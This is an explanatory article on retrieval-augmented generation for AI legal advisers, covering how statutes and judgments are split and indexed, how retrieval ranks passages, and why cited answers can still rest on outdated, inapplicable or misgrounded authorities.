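# Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Regulations and Precedent Cases: How It Grounds AI Advisers and How It Fails

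## How retrieved law is meant to ground an AI adviser's answer

An AI adviser is a system built on a large language model that tells people what the rules require or permit in their situation. A tenant may ask one about an eviction notice, or a benefits officer about a claimant's entitlement. The language model has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and it can write a fluent answer to either question even without access to the relevant law. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a standard way to supply that law. The system searches a collection of legal texts, called its corpus, and adds the results to the model's input before the model answers. This is meant to produce advice that rests on real law and that a reader can check.

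### Answering from memory

Without retrieved text, a model works "closed-book", from what it learned in training. Training leaves it with a compressed picture of its sources rather than a copy, and because legal citations follow regular formats, it can easily produce one for a case that never happened. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two New York lawyers and their firm over a court filing that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research testified that he had believed the chatbot "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

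*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) made the first systematic measurements soon afterwards. It tested four models of the time on 14 kinds of question about 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what its central holding was. On those with a checkable answer, the share of false responses ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2, though later work by the same group gives the range as 58% to 82%. Errors were most common for the lowest courts, for little-cited cases, and for the oldest and newest Supreme Court decisions. This is a problem for an adviser because most people's disputes never come near the Supreme Court. The models also overstated their confidence, and most tended to accept false premises, for instance by giving the year a case was overruled when the Supreme Court had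 never overruled it.

Those results are now out of date, at least for statutes and the strongest models. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 current models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law and invented none of them. At the other extreme, 53% of the sections that Nemotron 3 Nano Omni cited did not exist. Nemotron is a small open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, so an organisation that wants to keep its clients' data in-house may well choose a model like it.

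Language models seem to find case law harder to recall than legislation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), annotators rejected 66.9% of the precedents that o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus mentioned, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. Progress has also been uneven. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for US legal documents. The share of hallucinated case citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

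Citing a section that exists is also much easier than citing the one a court would apply. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared each model's citations with the court's own using F1, a score that penalises both missing and superfluous sections and equals 1 for a perfect match. When answering from memory, 12 of the 13 proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Even a model with perfect memory would lack laws and rulings issued after its training ended, and the person receiving its answer could not see what the answer was based on.

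### From question to cited answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced RAG in the form that most later systems adapt. Its corpus was Wikipedia, but the steps are the same for law. Suppose a woman in Thailand asks whether she may collect her late sister's old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The sister left no spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary.

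1. Before anyone asks a question, the operator divides the corpus into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For every passage the system computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
2. When the question arrives, the part of the system called the retriever computes an embedding for it too, and ranks the passages by how well their embeddings match the question's.
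3. The retriever keeps the first *k* passages, where *k* is a number that the designer sets (five or ten when Lewis and colleagues trained their system). Here one of them should be section 77 quater of the Social Security Act, which lists the heirs who may receive the lump sum.
4. The system joins the passages to the question and hands both to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. The generator replies that a sister may receive the money when no closer heir exists, and cites the section.

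Lewis and colleagues expressed the procedure as a probability. For a question *x*, a passage *z* and an answer *y*,

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the *k* retrieved passages. The first factor grows with the match between the two embeddings. The second is the probability that the generator would write *y* after reading that passage with the question. An answer therefore scores well if it is likely given the passages that rank highest. The legal research tools that Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) studied in *Hallucination-Free?* follow a simpler scheme in outline, in which the retrieved documents and the question go into the model's input together. Either way, a section that the retriever ranks just below the cut-off contributes nothing, however decisive it may be. And the ranking measures likeness of text; it has no term for whether a section is in force.

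One attraction of the method for legal advice is that an operator can keep the law current by updating the corpus, without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues tested this kind of updating with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. With a Wikipedia index from the matching year, their system named the right leader 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the index from the wrong year, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The result is also a warning for law, because it shows how closely the answers follow the corpus, even when it is out of date.

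Retrieval also gives the generator specific wording to work from, so it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues asked people to compare 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair generated by the RAG system and the other by the same generator without retrieval. The evaluators judged the RAG question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other more factual in 7.1%.

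Retrieval also lets people read the sources. The passages are ordinary text, so an AI adviser can show the section beside the claim and a lawyer can open it.

All of this evidence comes from encyclopedia questions and a 2020 generator that was tiny by present standards, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how accurate such a system would be on legal questions. On one set of questions, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, because the generator was still using what it had learned in training. That helps in a quiz, but in legal advice it means that a citation next to a sentence doesn't prove the sentence came from the cited text.

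### What makes a text the governing law

The sister's question involves a statute, which is a law that a legislature has passed. A regulation is a rule that a ministry or agency makes under a power granted by statute. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts use in deciding similar cases. The part that counts is its holding, which is what the court decided on the point before it, not the parties' arguments or the court's side remarks. A precedent is binding if the later court must follow it, typically because it comes from a higher court in the same system. It is persuasive if the later court may consider it but is free to depart from it, as with a decision from another state or country. A court's or legislature's jurisdiction is the territory and subject matter over which it has power.

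Law also changes. A legislature can amend a statute by changing its wording, or repeal it by ending its effect. A court with sufficient authority can overrule a precedent by rejecting its rule. Many laws come into force some time after the legislature passes them.

All these terms describe acts of institutions, so similarity of wording is a poor guide to what the law is. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) draws on the legal theorists Hans Kelsen and H. L. A. Hart to make this point. Kelsen held that each rule takes its validity from a higher one, and Hart that every legal system has rules about how its other rules are made and changed. On this view, a provision is in force at a given time only if some recognised legal act brought it into force by then and no later act has repealed, suspended or replaced it. An embedding of the provision's text records none of those acts.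 A court with binding authority can also change a provision's legal meaning by reinterpreting it, even if the wording stays the same.

The case of the two sisters, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues take from a 2014 decision of the Thai Supreme Court, shows the difficulty. The court rejected the surviving sister's claim because the 1999 version of section 77 quater applied, and it did not include siblings among the heirs. The legislature added them in 2015. An adviser that retrieves today's text will answer that she can claim, which is wrong for her but could well be right for someone whose sister died last month. The search shows no visible error, because the section exists, its number and wording are correct, and it deals with exactly this subject.

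A retrieved text can also fail to apply for reasons other than its date. Magesh and colleagues point out that the applicable rule may differ between jurisdictions, and that a text from the right place and time may still not apply because a special condition is not met. When a special rule conflicts with a more general one, the model may follow the general rule over the retrieved passage only because it saw far more text about the general rule in training. An inapplicable authority is a real legal source that does not govern the question because of its place, date, subject or rank.

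### Correct answers and grounded answers

A cited answer can therefore be wrong about the law and, separately, about its source. Magesh and colleagues built their evaluation of legal research tools on this distinction. They illustrate it with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court settled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015).

| Label | Meaning | Example answer |
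|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | True and relevant, and the key claims cite legal sources that apply and support them | The Constitution protects the right, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| Correct but misgrounded | True, but the cited source does not support the claim or does not apply | The Constitution protects the right, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* (a 1966 case on police questioning) |
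| Correct but ungrounded | True, but the key claims have no citation | The Constitution protects the right |
| Incorrect | Contains false information | There is no right to same-sex marriage in the United States |

A partial answer counts as correct if everything in it is true, and a refusal to answer is neither correct nor incorrect. The researchers call an answer a hallucination only if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A misgrounded answer misstates what the authority supports. An ungrounded answer leaves the reader to find the authority, so they treat it as merely incomplete.

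Computer scientists generally use "grounded" in a different sense. They call an answer grounded if it is faithful to the documents the model received, even if those documents are irrelevant or inaccurate. If an adviser answers a tenant in Texas by retrieving a Californian statute, summarising it faithfully and citing it, a computer scientist would call the answer grounded. Magesh and colleagues would call it correct but misgrounded if Texan law is the same, and incorrect if Texan law is different. The "yes" in the Thai case is also grounded in the computer scientists' sense, because it is faithful to the text that produced it.

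This difference matters to anyone who buys or tests such a system. Software can check whether the retrieved passages support each sentence of an answer, but the resulting score measures only the generator's fidelity to those passages. It does not measure whether the retriever found the law that governs the question, so a reader who takes "grounded" in the legal sense will greatly overestimate what the score shows.

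### Real citations behind wrong answers

Vendors have used "hallucination" just as loosely. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant US legal research companies, advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI tool. Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of answers from three commercial tools. They say the LexisNexis claim is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, they note, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would be hallucination-free.

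In one test, researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision by a different judge that hardly any later decision has cited. The name "Luther" may be the only connection between the question and the case. Another answer, on abortion restrictions, is more troubling because a careful user could miss the mistake. The tool applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a later case that describes *Casey*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so a user who checked that it existed and was still good law would have found nothing wrong.

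A large share of the AI errors that reach the courts involve real authorities cited for propositions they do not support. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public database that by October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 933 (about 42%) included an error of this kind. The figure does not separate ordinary chatbots from tools with retrieval, so it does not show whether retrieval reduces these errors or only removes the invented cases. De Martim argues that errors do shift in this way, from fabricated sources to real ones that are out of date, incomplete or without proper legal footing. The argument is plausible, but de Martim offers it as a diagnosis rather than a measurement.

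Misgrounded citations take much more work to catch than invented cases. A reader can usually detect an invented case by trying to look it up. To catch a misgrounded citation, the reader has to open the source, understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the same research for general readers, suggests that misgrounded citations may do more harm than invented cases, because a source that looks authoritative encourages undue trust. The risk is presumably greatest for people without legal training, who can open the link but are much less able than a lawyer to judge whether the case applies to them.

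## Dividing statutes and judgments into searchable passages

A retriever can return only the units in its index, so someone must decide in advance what counts as a passage. A whole statute is usually too large because one embedding would have to represent hundreds of rules. A question about any one of them would match the embedding only weakly, and the generator would receive far more text than it needs. A single sentence may be too short to state a rule.

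### From document to index

Official texts often arrive as scans or PDF files, so the operator first has to recover clean text. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for the Bangladesh Labour Act. The program rejoins sentences that run across a page break, using the punctuation at the end of the page to judge whether a clause is complete. It then looks for markers of the Act's structure, such as chapter headings, section and subsection numbers, and provisos (clauses that qualify the rule before them). It starts a new passage only where the Act's own numbering starts a new unit.

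Errors at this stage are easy to miss because a section missing from the index produces no warning. Singh, Tripathi and Singh (*StrucChunk*, 2026) traced nine failed searches of India's Code of Criminal Procedure to sections that their software had not extracted from the PDF, so no ranking method could have found them.

The operator then chooses where to cut:

- Fixed-length splitting cuts after a set number of words or characters, often with some overlap between neighbouring passages.
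- Recursive splitting also aims at a set length but prefers to cut at a natural break, such as the end of a paragraph or sentence.
- Model-drawn splitting has a language model read a stretch of text and choose where the next passage should start.
- Structural splitting follows the document's own articles, sections or subsections.

*Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) illustrates the difference between structural and fixed-length splitting with § 535 of the German Civil Code, on leases. The first subsection sets out the landlord's duties, and the second obliges the tenant to pay the rent. Structural splitting can keep each subsection as its own passage. In the paper's fixed-length version, the first passage ends partway through the landlord's duty to maintain the property, and the second combines the rest of that duty with the tenant's duty to pay rent.

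Finally, the system computes an embedding for each passage, usually from that passage alone. The embedding of a subsection then doesn't reflect the title of the Act, the chapter heading or the neighbouring subsections, even where a lawyer would need them to understand the text.

### Context that splitting removes

De Martim gives an example from Article 150 of the Brazilian Constitution. Someone asks whether Brazilian law exempts religious organisations from taxes, and the retriever returns item VI(b): "religious entities and temples of any cult, including their assistance and charitable organizations". These words name a group of organisations but don't state any rule about them. The rule appears only when the reader puts the item back under the text that governs it:

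1. The opening clause of Article 150 prohibits the Union, the states, the Federal District and the municipalities from doing certain things.
2. Item VI identifies one of those things as levying taxes on the classes that follow.
3. Item VI(b) names religious entities and temples as one of the classes.

De Martim calls this failure "mereological blindness", after the philosophical study of parts and wholes. It can happen even if the index records that item VI(b) belongs to Article 150, because the software may still pass only the item to the generator. Similarity scores don't solve the problem because similarity is the same in both directions, while legal dependence runs one way. The item has no effect without the opening clause, which doesn't depend on that particular item.

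An operator could avoid this by indexing Article 150 as one passage. The passage would also include § 4, which limits the exemption to assets, income and services connected with the organisations' essential purposes, but it would still lack the case law. According to *A imunidade tributária dos templos de qualquer culto na interpretação da Constituição*, a study on the website of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, a divided Supreme Court turned this restriction into a clause that extends the exemption to the organisations that own the temples. An adviser that retrieved the complete article and read § 4 literally could therefore give too narrow an answer.

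Dividing a statute into passages can just as easily separate a rule from its exception. Under § 112 of the German Civil Code, a minor whose legal representative has authorised them to run a business, with the family court's approval, can make the contracts that the business requires. The next sentence excludes transactions for which the representative would need the court's approval. When Prior and colleagues had a language model choose the passage boundaries, it put the rule in one passage and the exception in the next. An AI adviser that retrieved only the first passage would overstate which contracts the minor can make.

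Definitions can be harder to restore because a provision may rely on one without citing it. A section that gives rights to a "consumer" depends on the definition in § 13 of the Code but may contain no reference for software to follow.

An explicit cross-reference can lead the search to the wrong passage. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) gives the example of a rule that costs incurred by the police are reimbursed in the cases listed in paragraph 4(1), which covers officers who fail to complete their training through their own fault. If someone asks whose costs are reimbursed in that situation, the search may return paragraph 4(1) because it mentions training and fault, and miss the reimbursement rule, which contains the answer but mentions neither.

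### The right clause from the wrong document

A passage can also lose the identity of the document it came from. A standard confidentiality clause reads much the same in hundreds of contracts, and it may refer to the parties only as "the Recipient" and "the Disclosing Party". Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often this sends a search to the wrong contract. Their measure, document-level retrieval mismatch, is the share of the top *k* passages that do not come from the document containing the answer:

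mismatch at *k* = (passages among the first *k* from other documents) ÷ *k*

Suppose a user asks whether a company called Alder allows the recipient of its confidential information to develop something similar independently. With *k* = 5, the retriever might return these passages:

| Rank | Passage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exception for independent development | Birch agreement |
| 2 | Title and names of the parties | Alder agreement |
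| 3 | Exception for independent development | Cedar agreement |
| 4 | Definition of confidential information | Alder agreement |
| 5 | Exception for independent development | Dunn agreement |

Three of the five passages come from other agreements, so the mismatch rate is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The other two count as matches because they come from the right agreement, but neither answers the question, so a low mismatch rate doesn't guarantee a useful result. The rate also can't reach zero when *k* exceeds the number of passages in the right document. If Alder's agreement had 20 passages and *k* were 64, at least 44 of the results (69%) would have to come from other documents.

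Reuter and colleagues used LegalBench-RAG, a 2024 benchmark that tests retrieval separately from answer writing. It covers general contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and the privacy policies of mobile apps. They split the documents recursively into 500-character passages without overlap and embedded them with the open model gte-large. Among 362 non-disclosure agreements, the mismatch rate was above 95%. For a question about Evelozcity's agreement, the top result was the heading of another company's agreement.

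To fix this, they had GPT-4o mini summarize each document in about 150 characters, then put that summary at the start of every passage before computing the embeddings. This takes only one extra model call per document. In the Evelozcity case, the summary named the company, and the search then returned one of the two relevant snippets from the right agreement.

Reuter and colleagues say that the summaries roughly halved the mismatch rate. With summaries, the rate averaged 19.29% over seven values of *k* from 1 to 64. The rates without summaries appear only as separate curves for the four collections, so there is no overall average to compare with this one. The 95% figure is not a suitable baseline because it covers only the non-disclosure agreements. Even with summaries, the retrieved passages contained on average only 41.8% of the text needed to answer.

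The researchers also worked with two legal experts on instructions for more distinctive summaries of non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies, covering details such as the parties, the duration and the governing law. Lawyers would find these summaries more useful for telling contracts apart, but generic summaries gave better retrieval in nearly every setting. For the Evelozcity question, the search using the expert-guided summary found the right agreement but returned its introductory boilerplate. The expert-guided summaries may have done worse because a small embedding model has to compress the summary and the clause into the same list of numbers, so a dense summary can outweigh the clause. Very specific details may also suit fewer questions. The researchers tested neither explanation, but longer summaries reduced the share of needed text found, from 41.8% at 150 characters to 37.8%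 at 300, which fits the first.

Reuter and colleagues tested only contracts and privacy policies in English, not legislation or case law. The 95% rate came from searching near-identical documents with questions that named one of them, so it does not estimate how often a search of statutes goes to the wrong Act. Some legislation is similarly repetitive, for example where many states enact the same model law or many towns copy the same by-law. But a tenant who asks about a deposit seldom names the Act, which gives a document summary less to match. The remedy probably works best for questions that mention a place or a particular law, and less well for the everyday questions the public would ask an AI adviser.

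### Splitting along legal boundaries

Similar confusion can occur inside one statute. India's Code of Civil Procedure has 51 Orders, each with its own numbered rules, so "Rule 1" appears again and again. StrucChunk, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, deals with this by adding a passage's place in the statute to its text:

1. It keeps a section whole unless it exceeds 768 tokens (words or parts of words), and divides longer ones at paragraph or sentence ends.
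2. It puts a line such as "CrPC 1973 > Chapter XII > Section 167" at the start of each passage.
3. It adds a 200-character summary of each provision that the section refers to, up to three.

Singh and colleagues compared this with ordinary splitting, using the BGE-M3 embedding model. In the first four rows below, recall at 5 is the share of questions for which at least one needed section appeared in the first five results. The last row gives the share of the needed characters that appeared in the first eight results.

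| Texts | Questions | Best result with ordinary splitting | StrucChunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Code of Criminal Procedure | 501 | 0.557 | 0.804 |
| Indian Code of Civil Procedure | 501 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | 501 | 0.818 | 0.868 |
| Thai financial statutes | 3,730 | 0.594 | 0.856 |
| LegalBench-RAG contracts and policies | 776 | 23.6% | 48.2% |

The Thai questions are the best test of StrucChunk on statutes, because other researchers wrote them. On these, making each section a passage scored 0.861, slightly better than StrucChunk. StrucChunk's additions helped with questions about sections that contain cross-references (0.832 against 0.813) but made results slightly worse on the rest (0.868 against 0.884). Ordinary splitting scored low partly because about 30% of the questions concerned sections longer than its 553-character passages, and the test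 counted all of these as misses, whatever the retriever returned. On the remaining questions it scored 0.845.

The Indian and EU results come from questions that the researchers wrote with AI help. Many of the questions give the section number, which StrucChunk adds to the passage, but a person seeking advice rarely knows that number. A law graduate independently checked 100 of the Indian questions, but the paper gives the level of agreement as "X/100", apparently an unfilled placeholder.

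On the contracts and policies, StrucChunk retrieved twice as much of the needed text, but a smaller share of what it returned was relevant (2.07% of characters against 3.85%). It probably returned nearly four times as much text, based on average recall divided by average precision, so some of the gain may come from longer passages rather than better boundaries.

Prior and colleagues tested the boundaries themselves more realistically, comparing 21 ways of indexing the German Civil Code on 525 questions from laypeople, using Google's gemini-embedding-001. One question concerned a tenant who had moved to Berlin and wanted her deposit back after a change of landlord. Indexing by subsection did best, but found only 47% of the needed sections in the first ten results. Indexing by section found 46%. Indexing by sentence or smaller statement did somewhat worse, but not significantly. Fixed-length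 and model-drawn splitting came last. Model-drawn splitting was also by far the slowest, taking 9 to 12 hours to build an index, compared with 51 seconds for whole sections. The scoring may favour structural splitting a little, because the correct answers were whole sections.

Smaller passages look better when the amount of text to be read counts against the score. Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026), in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, searched 58 German codes using the facts of 12,037 cases from the Federal Court of Justice. They took the share of provisions cited by the court that appeared in the first five passages, and divided it by the average passage length in thousands of words. For finding the right section, sentences scored 3.20, blocks of 100 words 1.10 and whole sections 0.85. This measure strongly favours short passages. Multiplying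 the scores by passage length shows that the 100-word blocks found only about 11% of the cited sections, and subsections, which average 71 words, about 14%. Siddig and colleagues attribute such low figures to the gap between the everyday language of the facts and the abstract wording of the codes.

A system can search small units and then give the generator the larger unit around each one. Prior and colleagues do the first half of this when they map each retrieved sentence back to its section. The generator then has more text to read. Siddig and colleagues found that adding the full section to each subsection raised the average length from 71 words to 415. For legal advice, the longer text seems worthwhile in most cases because it is likely to include the conditions and exceptions. Neither group tested whether the longer text improves the answers.

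### Restoring the links between provisions

No choice of passage boundaries can bring together provisions from different parts of a statute. One solution is to store links between passages. Faria and colleagues make each proviso a separate passage with a compulsory link to the rule it qualifies. They also record cross-references, including every section in a list such as "sections 12, 14 and 19". After the first search, the system fetches the linked passages, even if their wording has little in common with the question.

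Another solution is to write the missing context into the passage. In contextual retrieval, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a language model reads the whole document and writes a short explanation for each passage. For the police rule, the model could write that paragraph 4(1) concerns training that an officer failed to complete. This takes more computation than the document summaries that Reuter and colleagues used, because it needs a model call for every passage. A third method, late chunking, runs the embedding model over the whole document and then divides the result, so each passage's embedding reflects the text around it.

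Jalocha and Michelsen tested contextual retrieval on Danish and Polish law, with questions designed so that only a cross-reference could identify the right passage. The best versions found it among the first ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. The questions were deliberately hard, since the researchers filtered them using a retriever that had no added context. About a fifth of the questions they checked by hand were flawed. They attribute most of the remaining failures to the model that wrote the explanations, which suggests that a better model would help. Even when the search succeeded, the passage that explained the reference often ranked above the one with the answer, so a system that keeps only the first few results could still miss the rule.

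### Dividing judgments

Judgments seldom have the regular numbering that makes statutes easy to divide. They also mix the court's reasoning with the facts, the parties' arguments and accounts of earlier cases. A passage from the losing side's argument can read like a statement of the law once it is separated from the surrounding text.

In *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026) divide judgments of the Indian Supreme Court by the function of each sentence. A trained model gives every sentence a label, such as fact, argument, statute, precedent, reasoning or ruling. Their program joins neighbouring sentences with the same label into passages and splits any group of more than 15 sentences. When someone asks why the court decided as it did, the system searches only the passages labelled as reasoning or argument.

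This gives the generator information that ordinary splitting discards, but it depends on correct labels. Joining sentences adds another risk, because the program merges any one-sentence group into the group before it. Only 115 of the 9,102 sentences in the 30 judgments state the court's ruling, so a one-sentence ruling could easily end up in a passage with a different label. A search limited to rulings might then miss it.

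Sha and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model used as a judge rated at least 95% of the claims in the answers faithful to the retrieved passages, but only 38% to 44% of those passages relevant to the question. The researchers did not run the same questions with ordinary splitting, so it is unclear whether the labels improved the search.

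## Finding the rule that governs the question

The retriever has to pick a handful of passages from an index of thousands or even millions. Most systems do this by scoring each passage against the wording of the question. That often works, but people with a legal problem usually describe what happened to them, and the rule that governs it may share almost no words with their description.

### How a search ranks passages

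The older method counts words. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, gives a passage *d* the following score for a question *q*:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| ÷ L)]

The sum runs over the words *t* in the question. Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls the penalty for long passages. Common values are 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(t), or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If *n* of the *N* passages contain the word,

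IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)]

Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit, and the corpus has 10,000 passages. If 400 of them contain "landlord" and 40 contain "deposit", then "landlord" has a weight of 3.2 and "deposit" has a weight of 5.5. In a passage of average length, one occurrence of "deposit" adds 5.5 to the score, and three together add 8.7.

Keyword search gives a passage no credit for using a synonym of a word in the query. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) includes an Alabama provision under which a landlord must in some cases "return all security recoverable by the tenant". The provision never mentions a deposit, so the word "deposit" in a tenant's question would not match it.

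Embedding search can bridge that gap, because a good embedding model places "security" and "deposit" close together when both appear in texts about renting. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| · |d|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the results, and divides by the product of their vector lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with only two, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) scores 0.

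Keyword search is better than embedding search at matching exact wording, such as a section number or an unusual technical term, so many systems run both and merge the lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the raw scores and adds up 1 ÷ (60 + rank) for each passage across the two lists. A passage ranked first by keywords and fortieth by embeddings gets 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026, so it places below a passage ranked fifth in both, which gets 0.031.

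A reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, can then reorder the best candidates. It can pick up details that separately computed embeddings lose. Running it on the whole corpus would take too long, so it usually scores only the first 50 or 100 results, and it can't recover a passage that the first search left out.

### Measuring what the search found

Two measures describe the result:

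recall at *k* = needed passages among the first *k* ÷ all needed passages

precision at *k* = needed passages among the first *k* ÷ *k*

If the tenant's question depends on four provisions and the first ten results include three of them, recall is 75% and precision is 30%. If the fourth is at rank 20, recall over the first 20 results is 100%, but precision falls to 20%. Recall usually matters more for legal advice because the generator can't use a provision that wasn't retrieved, whereas it may be able to ignore irrelevant passages, although they do distract it.

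Many tests, including most of those for StrucChunk, use the looser version of recall, which requires only one of the needed passages. Scores can be much lower when all of them are required. Zheng and colleagues built Housing Statute QA from a database of legally trained researchers' answers to questions about eviction law across the United States. The dataset has 6,853 yes/no questions and about 1.8 million statutory passages, although each search covers only the relevant state or territory. The best embedding model they tested, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, found at least one labelled provision in the first ten results for 65% of the questions, but found all of them for only 36%. The share of questions for which it found every provision needed is somewhere between those figures, because some labelled provisions matter only to a broader question from which the yes/no version was derived.

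In the same test, E5-mistral found at least one labelled provision in its first 100 results for 84% of the questions. A perfect reranker working on those 100 results could therefore raise recall at 10 from 65% to 84%, but retrieval would still fail for the other 16%.

### From the facts to the legal issue

Law students learn to identify the legal issue in a set of facts before they look for the rule. A search that starts from the user's words skips this step. In one of the bar exam questions that Zheng and colleagues use, a private school that receives state grants fires a teacher for criticising its uniform policy, and the teacher sues for breach of constitutional rights. The facts concern uniforms, a lecture and a three-year contract, but the governing rule is about when a private body's conduct counts as the state's.

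To measure this gap, the researchers scored the similarity between the words in each question and those in the passage that answers it, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.07 for their bar exam questions and 0.09 for the housing questions. It was 0.26 or 0.27 for two widely used sets of general-knowledge questions and two sets built from court citations. Even a short housing question in legal language can use different words from the statute. One is about the "rebuttals" available to a tenant facing eviction, while the Alabama provisions that answer it refer to defences, counterclaims and waiver.

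BM25 found the labelled passage in its first ten results for only 5% of the bar exam questions, compared with 40% for the general-knowledge set Natural Questions. The 5% figure probably understates how well the search worked, because finding the right rule in a different case would still have counted as a failure. Courts restate common rules many times, and the corpus had about 857,000 passages, mostly from judgments.

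Magesh and colleagues found the same problem in commercial tools in spring 2024. They asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in prosecutions for morally wrongful acts. The tool relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. They also asked Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. It retrieved sources on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The answer depended on negligence, and the motion was only the procedural setting.

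Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Many of these errors also had other causes, so better retrieval alone might not have corrected them.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found similar mistakes in a more recent test, which asked the multi-state survey tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis about unemployment insurance. Both tools often cited provisions that had similar keywords but came from other areas of law, such as employment discrimination or workers' compensation. When asked whether each state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes for 20 states, sometimes because it relied on statutes that allow deductions for child support. The researchers class these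 as reasoning errors because the tool had the text and misread it, but it retrieved that text because it matched the question in almost everything except the kind of debt. Westlaw's tool also accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that would have made the question precise.

### The rule without its exception

A search can identify the right issue and still return only part of the law. In Germany, taking a blood sample from a suspect generally requires a judge's order. The police may order one themselves if waiting would endanger the investigation and, since August 2017, in certain traffic cases. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this provision in a question about a motorist suspected of drunk driving. If someone asks today whether the police needed a judge's order, the general rule matches the question closely.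 The traffic exception identifies the offences by their section numbers in the Criminal Code, so it may rank much lower, at least in an index that stores each sentence separately. An adviser that receives only the general rule will wrongly tell the motorist that the police broke the law.

This failure is hard to notice because a general rule reads like a complete answer. The looser measure of recall doesn't detect it either, because under that measure a search succeeds once it finds the general rule.

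Magesh and colleagues collected an answer of the same form from Ask Practical Law AI. US federal courts can admit a dying person's statement as evidence only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases, but the answer stated that the rule could in theory apply to any case that met its conditions. The researchers could not see exactly which text the tool had passed to its language model, so either the search or the model may have left out this limit.

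Financial rulebooks pose the same difficulty. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the conditions for an obligation are routinely elsewhere in the rulebook, so an answer has to combine several passages. It builds on ObliQA, a test that *RIRAG* (2024) introduced. ObliQA uses 40 regulatory documents, totalling about 640,000 words, from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own rules. A language model received passages containing obligations and wrote questions that a company's compliance officer might ask the regulator.

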